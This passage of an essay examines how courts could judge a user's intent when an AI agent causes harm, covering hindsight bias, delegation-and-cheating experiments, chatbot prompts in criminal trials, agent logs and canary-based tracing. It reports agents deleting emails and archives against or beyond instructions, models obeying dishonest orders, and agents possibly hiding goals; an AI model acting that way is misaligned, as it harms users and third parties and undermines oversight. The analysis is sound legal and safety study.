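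Knobe thought that moral judgment is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action, so people were not making a mistake. The Knobe effect distorts a verdict only where the law defines intent without regard to whether the result was good or bad. It is less of a problem under *dolus eventualis*, which in German law roughly requires that a person foresaw the harm and accepted it, as the chairman did. Replacing jurors with judges might not remove the effect, because Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde found in 2017 that professional judges were also more likely to call a side effect intentional the worse it was.

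### Judging the risk after the archive has gone

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in 1975. His participants all read the same description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had learned that the British won gave it 57.2%.

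Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether hindsight affects judgments of negligence in 1995. They asked one group whether a city should pay for someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter to reduce the risk of a flood, and 24% said yes. A second group learned that the city had not hired an operator and that a flood had followed, and 57% found the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

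This bias matters most to the user who set no limits, because the case against that user depends on what a reasonable person would have expected. In the earlier example, checking a list of folders cost $5 per run and prevented 80% of the harmful deletions, each of which cost $50,000. If a reasonable user would have put the chance of such a deletion at one in 20,000, the check would save only $2 per run on average, so skipping it was not negligent. But jurors who know the archive is gone might put the chance at one in 1,000. The check then appears to save $40 per run, and the same user looks careless.

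Hindsight can also make earlier warnings look clearer than they were. A user who had seen two unrequested deletions in 500 runs had fairly weak evidence of danger, but after a third, the first two look like part of an obvious pattern. Jurors may then decide that the user "must have known" of the danger, and judge a careless user to have been reckless. The bias has less effect on judgments of purpose, since jurors can think a loss was likely without thinking the user wanted it.

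The same problem affects Carro and Lagnado's foreseeability ratings. Every participant knew that the AI had hacked the bank before rating how far Henry could have foreseen it, and no group estimated the danger from his request alone. The average of about 40 in the first two studies therefore probably overstates how far he should have expected the hack. If a firm recorded its own risk estimate before running an agent, a court would at least have a figure that the accident had not influenced.

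## What shows whether a user meant it

Few users write down what they want or expect before they run an agent. Courts usually have to infer what people meant from what they did, and Just Security notes that American prosecutors can prove a state of mind with circumstantial evidence. Intent is hard to infer from a vague instruction. An honest user would write "cut the storage bill", and so would a user who hoped that the client's archive would disappear.

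### Letting a machine do the cheating

Some people do give vague instructions because they want something wrong done. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents in total. Reporting ten sixes would earn 60 cents, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents.

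The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program report for them. People in the rules group told the program which number to report for each possible roll. The examples group trained it by choosing one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The goal group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional, and about half of those who had the choice delegated. The two experiments gave very similar results.

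| Method of reporting | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Writing explicit rules | About 75% |
| Choosing examples | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can avoid explicitly telling the machine to cheat. Someone who writes rules has to spell out the lie, such as by telling the program to report a two as a six, while someone who turns a dial towards profit does not. But honesty also fell by about 20 points among people who wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected. Deniability cannot explain that drop, because those people stated their lies openly.

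The 15% figure also makes the effect of the dial look larger than it was. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. But random choice can't explain the whole result, because between a third and a half of people cheated to the fullest extent, far more than the one in seven expected by chance, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main findings also held when the researchers measured how much people inflated the rolls.

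### From a group to a single user

In this task, "maximize profit" in practice meant misreporting the rolls, despite its vague wording, because there was no other way to earn more. A user who understood this and chose that instruction is like the storage user who knows that the savings target requires deleting the archive. By contrast, a user who only asks for a lower bill leaves the agent several honest ways to achieve it.

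The experiment is a reason for a court to give less weight to a user's good character. People were assigned to groups at random in the first experiment, so the groups would probably have been about equally honest if everyone had reported their own rolls. Most of the people who cheated with the dial would therefore have been honest without it. A storage user's record of honest dealing is weaker evidence of innocence than it seems, though a vague prompt is not evidence of guilt.

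A later experiment was closer to how people use agents now. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in their own words, for a human and for a chatbot, and to say what they expected each to report. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate for explicit rules and far below the rate for the dial. People did not ask the chatbot for significantly more cheating than they asked of the human.

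Other people then read the instructions and judged that 40% were requests to cheat. For at least 15 of every 100 instructions, readers saw a dishonest request and the writer reported none. The readers may have been too suspicious, or the writers may have been reluctant to admit what they wanted. Most of the difference concerned requests for partial cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Most readers would see a hint there, but they might disagree about how many false sixes the participant was asking for.

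AI models obeyed openly dishonest orders much more often than people. GPT-4 complied with 93% of them and human agents with 42%, although the humans earned a bonus for following instructions. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. But if an agent would obey an open order, a dishonest user gains little by hinting instead, except a less incriminating record.

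The researchers also tested warnings, and the one that reduced cheating most was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's own message. A general reminder about fairness reduced it much less. A user who hoped for harm would therefore have more reason to leave out a specific limit than a general request to behave well, so including the specific limit is better evidence of sincerity.

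### What an investigator could look for

The table lists eight facts that might suggest a user wanted a divergence or accepted it, with an innocent explanation for each.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt hints at a forbidden method | The user wanted it done without asking openly | A joke or careless phrasing |
| The prompt has no limit, though this user normally writes one | The user left room for the harm | Haste, or a belief that a setting already covered it |
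| The agent had more access than the job needed | The user wanted it to be able to do the harm | Default settings, or ignorance of what the job needed |
| The user had seen similar divergences | The user knew of the risk | The user thought someone had fixed the fault |
| The user reran the agent until the harm occurred | The user was trying to cause it | Earlier runs had failed at the legitimate task |
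| The user did not stop the agent | The user accepted what it was doing | The user was not watching, or the stop command failed |
| The user kept the benefit | The user welcomed the result | The user did not know where the benefit came from, or could not undo the act |
| The user reported the harm late or never | The user had something to hide | The user had not noticed, or feared blame for an accident |

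These facts differ greatly in strength. A fact is useful only if users who wanted the harm are more likely to produce it than users who did not. In the language of probability,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | wanted the harm) / P(evidence | did not want it).

Suppose one in 100 users who write "cut the storage bill" wants the agent to destroy a client's archive. If 90% of those users would keep the savings afterwards, and so would 60% of innocent users, then learning that a user kept the savings raises the probability that the user wanted the archive destroyed only from 1% to about 1.5%. Suppose also that 40% of the malicious users, but only one innocent user in 1,000, would rerun the agent on that client's folder every night until the archive disappeared. Evidence of those reruns alone would raise the probability from 1% to about 80%. These figures are invented. A probability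 of 80% would still be well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Multiplying the effects of all eight facts together would be a mistake, because several can have the same cause. For example, a user who never looked at the results would keep the savings, report nothing and not stop the agent, without knowing that anything had gone wrong.

The facts are also evidence of different states of mind. Earlier departures from instructions mainly show that the user knew of a risk. *Jogee* allows a jury to infer intent from foresight, but the jury would normally want some sign that the user accepted the harm. What the user did afterwards, such as ratifying the deletion by keeping the savings, is weaker evidence of what they wanted beforehand.

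Preparation often reveals more about intent than anything in the prompt. Just Security compares two American prosecutions of companies accused of serving criminals. Staff at Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, removed explicit offers of sex for money and coached advertisers on how to get past its moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after several official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. Ignoring warnings was much weaker evidence of purpose than doing something useful mainly for the crime.

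Choosing an agent can also be a form of preparation. In an experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls preferred dishonest ones. If a storage user had compared two agents' records and picked the one that deleted files without asking, a court would want to know why the user made that choice.

### Yue and the user who had watched two deletions

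Almost every item on the list suggests that Summer Yue did not intend the deletions. She had set a limit, had seen the agent keep to her instructions in weeks of testing, tried to stop it, gained nothing from the loss and described it publicly herself. The agent was able to delete emails, but it would have needed that ability anyway for the deletions she planned to approve later. Some of this evidence is her own account, which a guilty person could also invent. Her messages to the agent are better evidence because she wrote them during the incident. She also had little reason to trick an agent into emptying her inbox, since she could have emptied it herself.

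The storage user who had watched two deletions is harder to judge. They could have given the same instruction whether or not they wanted files deleted. But they set no limit and left the agent able to delete files. Both facts count for more than they would with a new user, because this user had already seen why a limit was needed. Together they support a finding of recklessness, but not of purpose.

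More facts could settle the matter. Suppose the user had moved the archive into a folder called "temp" the day before, or the agent had already cut the bill without touching the archive and the user had run it again. Those acts make little sense unless the user wanted the archive gone. If the user instead phoned the client within an hour and asked the storage company to restore the files, a bad purpose would be very unlikely, but the user would still have started the agent knowing of the danger.

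### Prompts in criminal cases

Prosecutors now use chatbot conversations to show what the users were thinking. IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (2026) notes that these conversations lack the legal privilege that keeps a client's discussions with a lawyer out of court.

In South Korea, Kim So-young gave several men drinks containing a sedative, and two of them died. According to *'강북 모텔 연쇄 살인' 김소영, 무기징역 선고* (김, 2026), police first treated the case as one of causing injury, but changed the accusation to murder after finding that she had asked a chatbot whether someone could die from taking sleeping pills with alcohol.

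Kim said she had only meant to put the men to sleep. The court accepted that she might not have known at first that the drinks could kill, but found that she later learned this from ChatGPT and other platforms (The Korea Times, 2026, *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men*). It held that she had foreseen the deaths and accepted them, and sentenced her to life imprisonment in August 2026. Her questions showed what she knew rather than what she wanted. That can be enough under a rule like *dolus eventualis*, but the questions alone would not show that she thought death virtually certain, as *Woollin* requires.

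In another South Korean case, a man in his twenties received five years in prison for trying to kill his mother to hide his gambling debts. The court considered the crime especially serious because he had used an AI app to check the method and its likely result, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI에 “어디 맞아야 위험?”* (2026).

Prompts seem to have mattered less in the American trial of Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom prosecutors accused of starting a blaze that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles in January 2025. Investigators reviewed more than 8,000 of his interactions with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that jurors heard he had repeatedly asked for pictures of a city in flames months before the fire, and had sworn at the chatbot when it called the scenes too violent.

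The Associated Press (2026) reported that the judge had barred the pictures themselves, which the defence called "very, very prejudicial". She also told jurors that the chat records were evidence only of the defendant's possible motive, state of mind or intent, not of the central arson claims (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind*). This limit is sensible because very few of the many people who ask for violent pictures start fires.

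Jonathan Rinderknecht's first jury deadlocked 10 to 2 in favour of acquittal. One juror said there was "just not enough proof", KEYT reported. A second jury convicted him of arson in November 2026 (Scripps News, *Man accused of sparking deadly Palisades Fire found guilty of arson*, 2026). But the jurors cited his own testimony as key evidence (Eastman, *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*, 2026), so the verdict does not show that the prompts persuaded them.

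Prompts written after the event are weaker evidence of intent. Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri, asked ChatGPT for advice after damaging 17 vehicles. He pleaded guilty and received probation, according to Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026). Such questions can show that someone knows they did wrong, but a storage user who asks whether the client can sue may be frightened after an accident.

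None of these defendants had delegated the crime to an AI system. In the storage case, the prompt would be both the act that started the agent and evidence of what the user wanted. If the prompt was vague, the user's other conversations might explain it. If the user had asked a chatbot the day before how long the client could still recover a deleted archive, a prosecutor could use that question to connect the instruction with the loss. The user might reply that they were planning backups, and the prosecutor would then look for any sign of a backup.

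### What logs can prove

Andrew Ferguson of the FTC relied on agents' audit trails when he said that agents did what people had instructed them to do. A complete log can establish which account gave the instruction, what limits the instruction contained, what the agent had permission to do and which steps somebody approved. But it will not always support Ferguson's conclusion. A log of Yue's session, for example, would show an agent deleting emails after she had told it not to.

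Some logs keep the user's messages but not the summaries from compaction, so nobody can tell whether the agent still had the limit in its context when it acted. An approval can also mislead if the user clicked out of habit, though its timing may help show whether they did. Someone who approved a list of 300 folders two seconds after it appeared cannot have read it, so carelessness is more likely than knowledge.

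An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what its user meant. Suppose the storage agent wrote, "The user wants all old archives removed." This is only the agent's interpretation of a prompt that the court can read for itself. It may not even be the real reason for the deletion, as the Singapore group warned about models' written reasoning. An explanation requested after the loss is weaker still, because the wording of the question can shape the answer. The agent's words are more useful if the user saw them before the agent acted. If the agent warned that it was about to delete a client's only copy and the user replied "fine", the exchange is good evidence of what the user knew.

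Investigators could also run the same instruction many times on a copy of the files. One rerun would prove little, because the agent may act differently each time. If 95 of 100 reruns deleted the archive, a user who had worked with this agent for months probably expected the deletion, whereas one deletion in 100 would suggest that the user did not expect it. The test measures only how the agent behaves, so investigators would have to show separately that the user knew about this behavior. The test may be impossible if the vendor has since replaced the model.

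Outsiders often cannot get the logs. LaCasse reports that at the Senate hearing in September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a research group, said Congress should make developers disclose their incident logs to third parties. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, asked for human-readable logs of models' reasoning. Hobbhahn also warned that capable agents could hide their goals, so a readable log might still be misleading.

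### Finding the user

The client in the storage case knows which firm held the archive, but a stranger whose website an agent attacks may not know whose agent it was. Chocron and colleagues explain that the victim can see what the agent did but not the account behind it, while the company hosting the model has records of the account but cannot see what the agent did elsewhere. Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated their own side of the July break-in, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

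Chocron and colleagues propose linking the two sides with a *canary*, a distinctive piece of text that the agent will read. An authorised body, such as the police, places an unusual reference code in a support message or on a web page. When the agent reads the page, the code enters its prompt and therefore the vendor's log. The vendor searches a short period of its logs for the code to find the account. In tests, this worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to hide.

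A criminal could remove the code by having other software reword everything before the agent's model sees it. The researchers therefore also hide the signal in features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing those features would make the agent worse at its job.

The method requires the vendor's cooperation and does not cover people who run a model on their own machines. It also works only if the agent reads something new, so it can't trace an agent that did its damage in nine seconds and stopped. Even a successful search identifies only an account, so if five employees share the storage firm's login, investigators still have to find out who typed the instruction before they can ask what that person meant.
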